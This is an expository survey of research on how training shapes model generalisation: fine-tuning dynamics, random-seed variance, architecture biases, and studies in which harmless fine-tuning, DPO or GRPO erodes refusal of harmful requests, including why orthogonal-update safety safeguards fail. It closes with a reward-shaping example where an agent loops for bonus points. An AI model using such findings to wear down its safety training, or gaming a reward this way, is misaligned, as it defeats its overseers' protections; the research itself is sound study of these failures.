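Fine-tuning often consists of relatively few updates, so the theory of a single update can be more useful than a theory of where training ends. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how training on one answer changes the probabilities of others. For a single token, the formula, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies to models that refuse harmless requests, is

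change in log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

The model trains on prompt x and then makes a prediction for prompt x′. G is the difference between the model's current prediction on x and the target, so it shrinks as the model learns the example. K measures how similarly the predictions on the two prompts depend on the model's weights, and so how much of the update on x carries over to x′. A accounts for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, and η is the learning rate.

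*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes tests of this on models with 410 million to about 3 billion weights. When a model trained on good answers, rephrasings of those answers became more likely at first and less likely later. The formula explains both changes. While G is large, the update also raises the probability of similar answers. But making the trained answer more likely lowers the probability of all the others, and this effect dominates once G has shrunk. Scrambled, ungrammatical versions, which share little with the trained answer, became less likely throughout. The model also gave steadily more probability to answers that belonged to other questions in the training set. Ren suggests this may explain one type of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases it learned for another.

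The formula also applies to DPO, which lowers the probability of rejected answers. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 90%, B 9% and C 1%, and an update pushes C down. The gradient raises the scores of A and B in proportion to their current probabilities, so A's score rises far more. After a step of size one, A has about 95.6%, B 4.3% and C 0.2%. B has lost more than half its probability, although the update didn't target it. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. It is stronger when the rejected answer was already improbable, which developers can check before training.

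The squeezing effect is meant to explain why running DPO for too long can make even the preferred answers less likely, but the one-step theory doesn't predict this. If an update pushes the preferred answer, B, up as hard as it pushes the rejected answer, C, down, the squeezing cancels and B's probability rises to about 21%. Ren acknowledges the conflict but argues that the two pushes cancel only while both answers share the same opening words. After the answers diverge, he argues, the squeezing builds up over many tokens and steps. A toy model with 16 tokens behaved this way. For full-size models, his argument still only explains something already observed.

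*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated two effects of DPO training: making preferred answers more likely and making rejected answers less likely. On in-domain cases, pushing down rejected answers had no clear effect on the final result. On out-of-domain cases it did affect the result, but only later in training. A developer who tests only in-domain, or stops testing early in training, could miss much of the rejected answers' effect.

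### Curvature and safeguards

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. Some safeguards try to prevent this by keeping updates at right angles to the directions in weight space that safe behaviour depends on. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this protection fails because training follows a curved path.

A model with two weights shows how fine-tuning can damage safety even when its first step leaves safety untouched. The new task uses one weight, a, and safety depends on the other, s. Both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is −a + 0.1·a·s. The slope of the loss along s is 0.1·a, which is zero at the start, so the first step changes only a. Once a has grown, s begins to move too. After a short time t, a is about t and s is about −0.05·t². If the damage to safety grows with the square of s, it grows with the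 fourth power of t, so training twice as long does 16 times the damage. Springer and colleagues prove a general version for the early part of training. Their proof requires that safety depend on a few sharply curved directions, that the first update nearly avoid them, and that the curvature of the new task's loss bend the path towards them.

They call the damage inevitable when these conditions hold, but the proof covers ordinary training that merely starts out orthogonal. In the example, a safeguard that removed the s part of every update would keep s at zero. The argument against such safeguards is instead that the sensitive directions rotate as the weights change. A safeguard that keeps recomputing those directions might still work.

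The experiments support parts of the theory. In two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion weights, sensitivity to weight changes was concentrated in a few directions. When fine-tuning could change all the weights, the overlap between the changes and these directions mostly separated harmless datasets from harmful ones. It didn't reliably separate them for LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only small added matrices. Springer and colleagues calculated the overlap from the weight changes after fine-tuning, so it detected damage only after it had happened. They didn't measure the fourth-power law in these experiments, and they say the curvature term takes too much computation.

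The damage also varied greatly between models. Full fine-tuning on 100 mathematics problems raised the harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.24 to 3.42 in Qwen3-1.7B but only from 1.11 to 1.38 in Llama-3.2-3B. With LoRA, the Llama model's score didn't rise. The theory allows for such differences because the curvature depends on the model and the task, but it can't be used to predict them without a way to compute the curvature.

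### Forecasts for large models

Developers can sometimes use these theories to predict the direction in which training will change a large model. For example, they can expect a strong pattern in the data to displace a weaker one that predicts the same thing, or training against a rare answer to make the model's most common answer more likely. These predictions help developers decide what to test and when to stop training.

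Developers can't yet use any of these theories to predict how a particular large model will behave in a situation its training didn't cover, partly because the formulas need inputs that developers don't have. They can compare two solutions by their λ only after finding both, and a dangerous shortcut may be one nobody has thought of. They can measure the similarity K before fine-tuning, but while K reliably describes the next update, it describes a thousand updates only if it stays stable. For numerical forecasts, developers still have to rely on patterns fitted to experiments.

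## Same data, different random seeds

Changing the random seed keeps the data, the loss and the architecture the same, and usually changes only the starting weights and the order of the examples. If two such runs behave differently, then the training signal didn't determine that behaviour, and a developer couldn't have predicted it from what they normally know about the learner. Without simulating the run itself, no one could forecast more than the odds of each outcome.

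### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times from the same pretrained weights and on the same data. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On new examples like those in the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. In the training data, a sentence made up entirely of words from another sentence tends to follow from it. McCoy and colleagues also tested the models on examples where this pattern fails. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples like this, where the subject and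 object are swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

The runs gave similar results on some sentence pairs. When the first sentence was passive ("the student was stopped by the doctor") and the second reversed the roles ("the student stopped the doctor"), no model scored above 4%. A developer who had trained only one model could have predicted this failure in the other 99, but not their results on swaps.

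McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network with weak biases is equally likely to reach any of many low-loss solutions, so the one it reaches is a matter of chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up that found the models using sentence structure and those using the shortcut in separate low-loss regions of weight space. Training had apparently reached different kinds of solution, not just better and worse versions of one. As a remedy, McCoy and colleagues propose either a learner with stronger inductive biases or training data that covers more constructions. The first requires knowledge of the learner, while the second mostly requires knowledge of the task.

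### Systems closer to use

D'Amour and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on systems closer to deployment. They trained 50 image classifiers, and the standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test.

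For language, they pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are, so they could check whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking". Across occupations, the correlation between these ratings and the real share of women ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the run. The correlation had little to do with accuracy on the task, so a model didn't need strong gender associations to do well.

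Fine-tuned models that shared a pretraining run also tended to resemble each other. Some of the differences between models must therefore have existed before fine-tuning, but five pretraining runs were too few to show what the seed had changed inside the models.

### 278 runs of one small model

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied 278 small transformers that differed only in their pretraining seed. The models learned from statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified each city by a code and never gave its coordinates, so a model had to form something like a map on its own.

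Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task. Each model was given four cities and had to state the angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. In the training examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test mixed the two groups, which requires a single map that contains both. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct, and always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Yang and Park treated scores up to 0.205 as failure, because models whose pretraining had never connected the two groups could score up to 0.20.

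The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, but scores on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Of the 278 runs, 216 failed, 47 were borderline, and 15 reached 0.30, the threshold for a good run. Each score is the run's best at any point during fine-tuning. Some good runs later got worse, so a developer without the mixed test wouldn't know when to stop.

Pretraining loss did not identify the good runs. Runs with lower loss tended to score somewhat better (a correlation of −0.41), but only 2 of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were good, and picking 27 at random would yield one or two. To rule out small differences in loss as the cause, Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the point where each reached the same loss. The scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45 and correlated at 0.84 with the scores from the end of pretraining. Models with quite different internal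 maps can evidently predict the pretraining statements about equally well.

In-domain accuracy was no better a guide to which runs would generalise. The median run reached 0.89 on unmixed cities, and runs that failed the mixed test fitted these examples as well as runs that passed. Yang and Park attribute this to fine-tuning, which they say reshapes a poor map until it fits the training examples. Consistent with this, the runs that generalised worst had changed their weights the most. When Yang and Park added a penalty for changing the model's internal activity, in-domain accuracy varied more widely, from 0.10 to 0.86, and a cut-off at 0.70 separated the runs that generalised from the others quite well. A developer may therefore learn more from in-domain tests by making the training data harder to fit.

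The pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed. Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, and the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance in the scores. It accounted for 90% among seven models chosen to span the whole range, but choosing them that way inflates the figure. Every fine-tuning run starts with the map from pretraining and has little chance to build a new one. The fine-tuning seed still mattered for borderline models, one of which scored from 0.09 to 0.31 depending on the seed. McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs all started from the same pretrained weights, so they also show that the fine-tuning seed can matter a great deal.

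Yang and Park found that how well a pretraining run did depended on the combination of its starting weights and data order, so reusing a good run's starting weights with another data order gave no advantage. They paired the starting weights of each of ten runs with the data order of each, and pretrained every combination. How well a run had originally done didn't predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other starting weights.

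### Copying what a good run learned

A model's *representation* of an input is the pattern of internal activity that encodes it. To test whether representations caused the differences, Yang and Park changed the representations directly. In a separate version of the experiment, they fed each city's true coordinates into the model's internal activity, and the average score on the mixed test rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, the score stayed at 0.17. A correct map was therefore enough for good generalisation.

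They then copied the representation of one of the best runs, the teacher, into poor runs. To the usual loss they added the term

‖h₅(x; recipient) − h₅(x; teacher)‖²

where h₅ is the internal activity after the fifth of the six layers when the model reads text x. The recipient first trained with this term on ordinary pretraining text, then went through fine-tuning with the term still in place. For comparison, Yang and Park trained the same recipients to match the teacher's output probabilities on the same text. They also tried both methods on a model whose pretraining data never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere.

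| Recipient | Plain fine-tuning | Teacher's outputs copied | Teacher's representation copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| First poor run | 0.096 | 0.073 | 0.280 |
| Second poor run | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.271 |
| Model that never saw the groups related | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.320 |

Training the two poor runs to copy the teacher's outputs changed little because they already agreed with the teacher on 81% of next tokens, and the training raised this only to 83–84%. Giving the output-matching term five times the weight raised the scores only to about 0.11 and 0.10. The runs could produce nearly the same outputs as the teacher from a different internal map, and fine-tuning then built on that map. Two models can therefore pass the same tests but respond very differently to the same further training.

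The transfer was only partial, and even the full method left the recipients well below the best natural run. The copied representation also had to be preserved during fine-tuning. When Yang and Park dropped the extra term that did this, one recipient peaked at 0.20 and fell back to 0.13, while the other reached only 0.10.

Yang and Park repeated the experiment on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers have released ten pretraining runs at each of several sizes. The fine-tuning text described invented people, their cities and the countries those cities are in. The models were then tested on naming the countries of people whose cities they had learned, but for whom they had never seen the two facts combined. With plain fine-tuning, scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the ten models with 160 million weights, and from 0.30 to 0.54 across those with 410 million. Copying a strong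 run's representation into the weakest 160-million model raised its score from 0.22 to 0.40. As a control, holding that model to its own original representation gave only 0.26, so most of the gain came from the strong run's representation. At 410 million weights, copying beat the control in 22 of 24 settings that used deep layers. Copying from early layers didn't help, and an earlier attempt with middle layers and a stronger copying term had failed, so finding settings that worked took trial and error.

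These results show that the representation is the cause, but not which of its properties matter. Simple measures of its geometry barely correlated with the score. The best predictor was how easily the answer to the new task could be read from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The top tenth of runs by this measure included 7 of the 15 good ones. The results also don't show how common such large differences are, because Yang and Park designed the task so that the fine-tuning examples never included the kind of case used in the test, and nobody has repeated the experiment with pretraining runs as large as those used for deployed models.

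### Runs that barely differ

The same Pythia models look much more alike on ordinary benchmarks. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was consistent across seeds, with two outliers among the 50 runs. Both were at the largest size and had sudden spikes in their training loss.

Although the averages were stable, models trained from different seeds often disagreed on individual questions. Agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For questions with four equally popular options, that means two models gave the same answer about five times in eight. The two outliers and the use of a single fine-tuning seed may each account for part of the spread that Yang and Park found at 410 million weights. But the models with 160 million weights had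 no outliers and still differed after fine-tuning.

Seeds had a moderate effect in a study of safeguards. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models on two sets of harmless instructions and answers, using five seeds for each combination. They then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. The share varied most for a model with a billion weights after four passes through the data, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Part of this range is noise from the test, since the models picked their words partly at random. With 440 requests, this randomness alone can give a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points.

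Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every combination, so a developer could predict the direction of the effect from one run, but would need several to tell whether one safeguard works a few points better than another.

Test noise can also make a seed look important when it isn't. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. For the smaller one, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, which would fall to an estimated 0.21 with an unlimited test set. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so real differences between the models made up only about 7% of the variance. The top 15% of seeds on one set of examples were 0.09 points better than average on another, so picking the best seed would have gained almost nothing. For the larger BERT, the standard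 deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, and about 86% of the variance came from real differences between the models.

### What makes a seed matter

Ambiguity in the data is one factor that developers can control. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. Two rules fitted all the training questions: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. The rules give different questions for a sentence like "the dog that can swim will bark". The first gives "can the dog that swim will bark?", and the second gives "will the dog that can swim bark?"

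The training data also included statements that the model only had to copy, and Qin and colleagues varied these. When none of them had a clause in the middle, as the dog sentence does, the model didn't learn the grammatical rule with any of the 50 seeds. When all of them did, it learned the rule in most runs. With a mixture, the runs that stabilized scored either 100% or 0% out-of-domain, depending on the seed, and others alternated between the rules throughout training. Every model scored 100% in-domain.

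The variety of sentence structures mattered too. With fewer than 5 structures in the copied statements, the models memorised them. With 5 to 20, the results were unstable, and with 50 or more, the runs reliably learned the grammatical rule. A developer could use this finding to make seeds agree without a theory of how the models learn. But agreement doesn't show that the learned rule is right, since all 50 runs failed to learn the grammatical rule when the crucial sentences were missing.

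The effect of the random seed can depend on a model's size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models of several sizes, using 200 seeds for each size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40 digits. The smallest models all failed. Above a certain size, the runs formed two clusters, one that had learned to add the longer numbers and one that hadn't, and the share of successes grew gradually with size. They found a similar pattern when they reset the last layers of two language models with 80 seeds and retrained the models on text that included some multiple-choice questions. Some runs of the model with half a billion weights could answer in the required format and others couldn't, while all 80 runs of a model three times larger could.

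A larger model can also make the split between seeds sharper. On the question-forming task, with data that mostly favoured the grammatical rule, three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The extra layers let the models follow a rule consistently, but the seed still determined which rule. For a developer worried about what a capable model will do, this variation matters more than whether a small model learns to add.

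Seeds also matter more for properties that the loss doesn't reward. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten classifiers of handwritten digits, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They then used a program to try to prove, for each image, that no change below a given size could alter the classifier's answer. At one setting, the proof succeeded for 54% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between seeds.

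Rare cases behave similarly, because they contribute little to an average. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much next-token probabilities differed between Pythia models with different seeds during training. Late in training, the larger models slowly became more alike, while the smallest never did. Predictions were most similar across seeds for frequent tokens and function words such as "the", and less similar for nouns and verbs. For rare tokens, predictions differed more at the end of training than before it began, even though every model's loss had fallen almost steadily.

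## Same training, different architectures and starting models

Switching to a different model changes the learner far more than switching to a new random seed. The new model may have a different architecture, and it has usually learned different things before the developer's own training begins. Models from different companies tend to differ in both ways, so researchers who want to know which difference matters have to vary one while holding the other fixed.

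### One grammar task, many designs

*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) compared architectures on the task that Qin and colleagues later gave to 50 seeds of one transformer, turning statements into questions. It used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal state as they go. The training questions again fitted both the grammatical rule and the shortcut of moving the first auxiliary verb. In a second task, the networks changed sentences from the past tense to the present. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "my zebra by the yaks swims", but a network that matches the verb to the nearest noun writes "swim".

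McCoy and colleagues trained each design from 100 seeds. The table shows how often the median run followed the grammatical rule on sentences where the two rules give different answers. GRUs and LSTMs are two standard recurrent networks that engineers often treat as interchangeable. Attention lets a network use its earlier states as it produces output, with those states selected by position or by content.

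| Design | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, no attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, attention by position | 78% | 0% |
| GRU, attention by content | 17% | 0% |
| LSTM, attention by position | 5% | 0% |
| ON-LSTM | 5% | 5% |
| Tree-shaped GRU | 99% | 94% |

Scores on ordinary test sentences did not reveal these preferences. The LSTM with position-based attention wrote 98% of those sentences without error, more than the GRU that mostly followed the grammatical rule.

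McCoy and colleagues traced part of the difference between the GRU and the LSTM to the range of their internal values. A GRU keeps its values within a fixed range, whereas some of an LSTM's can grow without limit, which helps the LSTM count words and so find the first verb. Adding a limit to the LSTM raised its use of the grammatical rule from 5% to 43%, and removing the limit from the GRU lowered its use from 78% to 54%. Both changes went in the direction predicted by this guess about the mechanism. But the GRU didn't show the same preference for the grammatical rule in the tense task, where it took the shortcut every time.

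Designing an architecture to have a certain bias did not reliably produce that bias either. The ON-LSTM's designers meant it to discover the phrase structure of sentences, but it took the shortcut on both tasks. Only a network wired to match each sentence's correct grammatical tree followed the grammatical rule on both. When McCoy and colleagues gave it the wrong trees, it went back to the shortcut.

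They concluded that human-like grammar may require structure of this kind in the learner. Later work got the same result by changing the loss. McCoy and colleagues had counted errors only in the sentence the network wrote, while a language model's loss also covers the sentence it reads. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) found that an ordinary GRU trained with the language-modelling loss learned the grammatical rule for questions. Transformers trained with this loss followed the rule on about 75% of the deciding questions, averaged over five seeds. They did worse with four other losses, and changing their depth or width didn't close the gap. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is simpler when the network only has to choose one verb, but that phrase structure is simpler when it has to predict all the words.

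Training data can completely override the architecture's bias on this task. When McCoy and colleagues used training examples that fit only one rule, the tree-shaped and ordinary GRUs both learned whichever rule the examples supported, and got the first word of every question right. Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 such examples to 100,000 ambiguous ones, and their transformers generalised perfectly after a few thousand steps. A developer can therefore control which rule the model learns without knowing the architecture's bias, provided they have noticed the ambiguity.

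### Texture and shape

A better-known case comes from image recognition, though later work has revised the findings considerably. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. Four convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. All four had learned from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

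Geirhos and colleagues also showed that changing the training data could reverse this bias toward texture, which had looked like a product of the architecture. They repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. One of the networks, ResNet-50, chose the shape 22% of the time after ordinary training and 81% after training on the repainted images.

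In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that there was a texture bias. In the mixed pictures, the texture also filled the background, making it more prominent than the shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small-scale shape.

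With a modern training recipe, the same architecture kept 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled pictures, nearly as much as a vision transformer (64%). Some of this gain may be specific to the test, since modern recipes alter training images in ways that resemble the shuffling. Architecture may still play a part, because two other convolutional networks, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, kept less than a quarter of their accuracy despite improved training. But comparisons between families are hard to interpret. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) compares models only within a family, because its transformers were trained on more heavily altered images than its convolutional networks.

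The features a network relies on also depend on the kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with one standard recipe in three fields, it relied most on shape in everyday photographs, more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial ones. The measured preference of convolutional networks for texture held for one test, one dataset and one generation of training recipes.

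### Where architecture still shows

For language models, architecture makes little difference to average performance. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of models in training) to measure how well the loss on training data predicts the loss on other text. The pretraining data had by far the largest effect on this relation. Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which compresses what it has read into a state of fixed size, had nearly identical curves relating the two losses when they trained on the same data split into the same tokens.

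Some kinds of generalisation can still depend heavily on the architecture. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) tested models on tasks such as tracking the order of three items through a series of swaps. Two recurrent designs handled sequences of 1,000 steps with every seed. A transformer with the same training never succeeded on sequences longer than those it was trained on, and on the three-item task it failed even on new sequences of the lengths it had seen in training. *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (2026) trained a relative of Mamba and a small GPT-2 to predict the behaviour of simple physical systems over 30 steps. Both did about equally well up to step 30, but after that GPT-2's errors grew while the other model stayed fairly stable.

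The transformer did better on another task. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) trained a Mamba model and a transformer of equal size to compare quantities, using examples with the reasoning written out. The transformer generalised out-of-domain, while Mamba scored perfectly in-domain and almost zero outside it. A developer therefore can't rank the architectures in general and has to test them on the kind of generalisation they need.

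### Biases that follow the base model

Most developers who fine-tune a model choose among finished base models, so what the model has already learned matters to them at least as much as its design. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked where language models get their cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment like those people make. In anchoring, for example, a model allocating a budget may choose a larger share if the prompt first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. They scored each of 32 biases by the difference between a model's answers with and without such a nudge.

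Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both their own original instruction data and each other's, with three seeds for every combination. Models with the same base had more similar bias scores than models with the same instruction data, which suggests that instruction data was not the main source of the biases. On a scale where 1 means tight, separate groups and 0 means no separation, grouping the models by base scored 0.104 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028. For two of the biases, the original fine-tuned versions of OLMo and T5 had scores with opposite signs, and most models kept the sign associated with their base even after training on the other's data.

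A score of 0.104 is still low. Models with different bases were only about 12% further apart, on average, than models with the same base, so the base model is the stronger of two fairly weak influences. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining data, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama-2 and Mistral fine-tuned by others. Llama-2 and Mistral have much more similar architectures, which suggests that pretraining is the cause.

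### The last 500 million tokens

In a more tightly controlled experiment, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, held the architecture and nearly all of the pretraining fixed. They started from one checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with a billion weights, which had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They made six copies, or branches, and trained each on 500 million more tokens, about 1% of the earlier total. The branches differed only in the text used for this final window: ordinary web text, web text with a different filter, writing about norms and AI behaviour, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers, with critiques and revisions of them.

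All six branches then received the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, some of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, the web and safety branches were within about a point of each other on refusal, following instructions and general ability. One of the ability tests could hardly have revealed a difference, because the models scored about 25% on its four-option questions, no better than guessing. Three seeds are also too few to show that the branches were equal. But the safety branch refused slightly less than the web branch at this stage, so it had no early advantage in refusal.

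Lu and colleagues then trained every branch with DPO on 60,000 preference pairs about general helpfulness, which made all of them refuse fewer harmful requests. They measured the drop in refusals in percentage points on three sets of harmful requests. They also ran the same post-training on the original checkpoint without any final window.

| Test | No final window | Web text last | Safety text last |
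|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The content of the window mattered, but its effects would have been hard to predict. Neither mathematics nor the differently filtered web text protected refusal. The text about norms contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, yet its overall effect was close to zero. Synthetic educational text, which has no obvious connection with safety, helped on two of the three tests. After DPO, its branch was statistically indistinguishable from the safety branch in overall refusal.

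The order of the training data also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on both the safety text and the differently filtered web text, in opposite orders. DPO lowered refusal on the three tests by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points when the safety text came last, and by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points when it came first. Both branches were trained on the same material, so a list of their training data without the order would not have distinguished them.

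The effect also appeared when Lu and colleagues used GRPO instead of DPO. They trained the web and safety branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, rewarding only correct answers. Both branches learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7%, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. On a second arithmetic task, the losses were 18.2 and 10.5 points. When they repeated the DPO experiment with Pythia-1B, from another model family, the losses were 25.3 and 10.5 points. In that experiment, the safety branch started almost five points below the web branch after fine-tuning but ended ten points above it.

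How far this applies to deployed models is uncertain, because the effect faded when the models were trained on more text before the final window. On the full set of test requests, the safety branch's advantage was 9.1 points when the window followed 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points (with a standard deviation of 4.5) after 504 billion, and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to the window's shrinking share of all the training text. A second result supports this: a window of only 5 million tokens at the early checkpoint also had almost no effect. A window of 1% after 4 trillion tokens would contain 40 billion tokens, and they didn't try one that large.

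The safety branch wasn't clearly safer, either. It kept a broad tendency to refuse and refused more harmless borderline requests than the web branch, but a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. Its general ability was also about 0.9 points lower.

Lu and colleagues found no mechanism. In the one seed they checked, DPO moved the weights of both branches by the same amount, which counts against the obvious explanation that it changed the safety branch less. The developer has only a measured regularity, limited to small models and a final window of about 1%.

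### Do large models become alike?

If capable models all came to represent the world in the same way, their histories might matter less. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that this is happening. They found that as vision and language models grow, the items represented as similar in one are increasingly represented as similar in the other. One way to measure this is to give an image model a set of pictures and a language model their captions, then list each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. If the two lists share three items on average, the overlap is 0.3. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

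Part of the apparent trend may come from how researchers measure it. Large models and searches over many pairs of layers can produce high similarity scores by chance, so *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the scores by comparing them with scores for randomly matched items. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the growing agreement about neighbours survived this correction, but the growing similarity of the overall arrangement largely disappeared. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues reply that the correction itself can cause this disappearance when applied to the best-matching layers, so they consider the wider claim still open.

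Shared architecture accounts for some of the similarity between models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models had an average similarity of 0.864, on a scale up to 1, while trained ones had 0.612. Models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights agreed mostly in how they processed their input, and this agreement didn't extend to how they reasoned from it. High similarity is therefore weak evidence that models have learned the same things, though trained models may still become more alike as they improve.

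Even strong convergence between models would leave much of the steering problem unsolved. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two representations can match on one set of inputs and differ on others, just as behaviour can differ between in-domain and out-of-domain inputs. Models can also behave similarly while computing differently. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) found that an attention-based model and Mamba both generalised on a retrieval task using entirely different internal solutions.

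### What a checkpoint's scores leave out

Two models that behave identically can respond differently to further training, because the response can depend on how their weights produce the behaviour. Suppose a model multiplies its input by the product of two weights, a and b. In one copy both weights are 1, and in another they are 10 and 0.1. The two copies give the same output for every input, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. But a small step of gradient descent changes the product in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 for the first copy and about 100 for the second. The same training example therefore changes the second copy's behaviour about 50 times as much. Lu and colleagues' branches learned new tasks equally fast, but the hidden difference between them affected what they lost in the process.

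A test can also miss a rule that the model has learned but mostly doesn't follow. Ahuja and colleagues examined a transformer partway through training, when it used the grammatical rule on 30% of the deciding questions. When they switched off some of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words, the remaining network used the rule every time, and when they switched off a different set, it never did. The same procedure failed on untrained networks, so it had not simply created the two rules. Both rules were usually still present late in training, when the full model mostly followed the grammatical one. Further training could conceivably strengthen the other.

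Lu and colleagues recommend that developers report what a model was last trained on alongside its test scores. Someone who has the checkpoint can also apply the planned training to a copy and compare its behaviour before and after. This comparison would have exposed the difference between the web and safety branches without any theory of its cause, but only if they had thought to measure refusals after arithmetic training.

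## How one reward acts on different learners

In reinforcement learning, the learner writes its own answers and the developer only scores them, so the same reward acts on different answers when the learner is different. Machine teaching avoids this problem because the teacher picks every example. Research on simulated agents, much of it older than today's language models, distinguishes the behaviour that earns the most reward from the behaviour that a particular learner will reach.

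### Bonuses that leave the goal unchanged

A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy earns the most reward. Suppose an agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor and gets 1 point for reaching cell 3, where the task ends. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ = 0.9, so the direct route earns 0.9² = 0.81. An agent that starts by moving at random learns nothing until it happens to reach cell 3, so the designer may want to add a bonus for progress. But if every step to the right earns a bonus of 1 point, walking back and forth between cells 0 and 1 forever earns about 5.26, while the direct route earns only 3.52.

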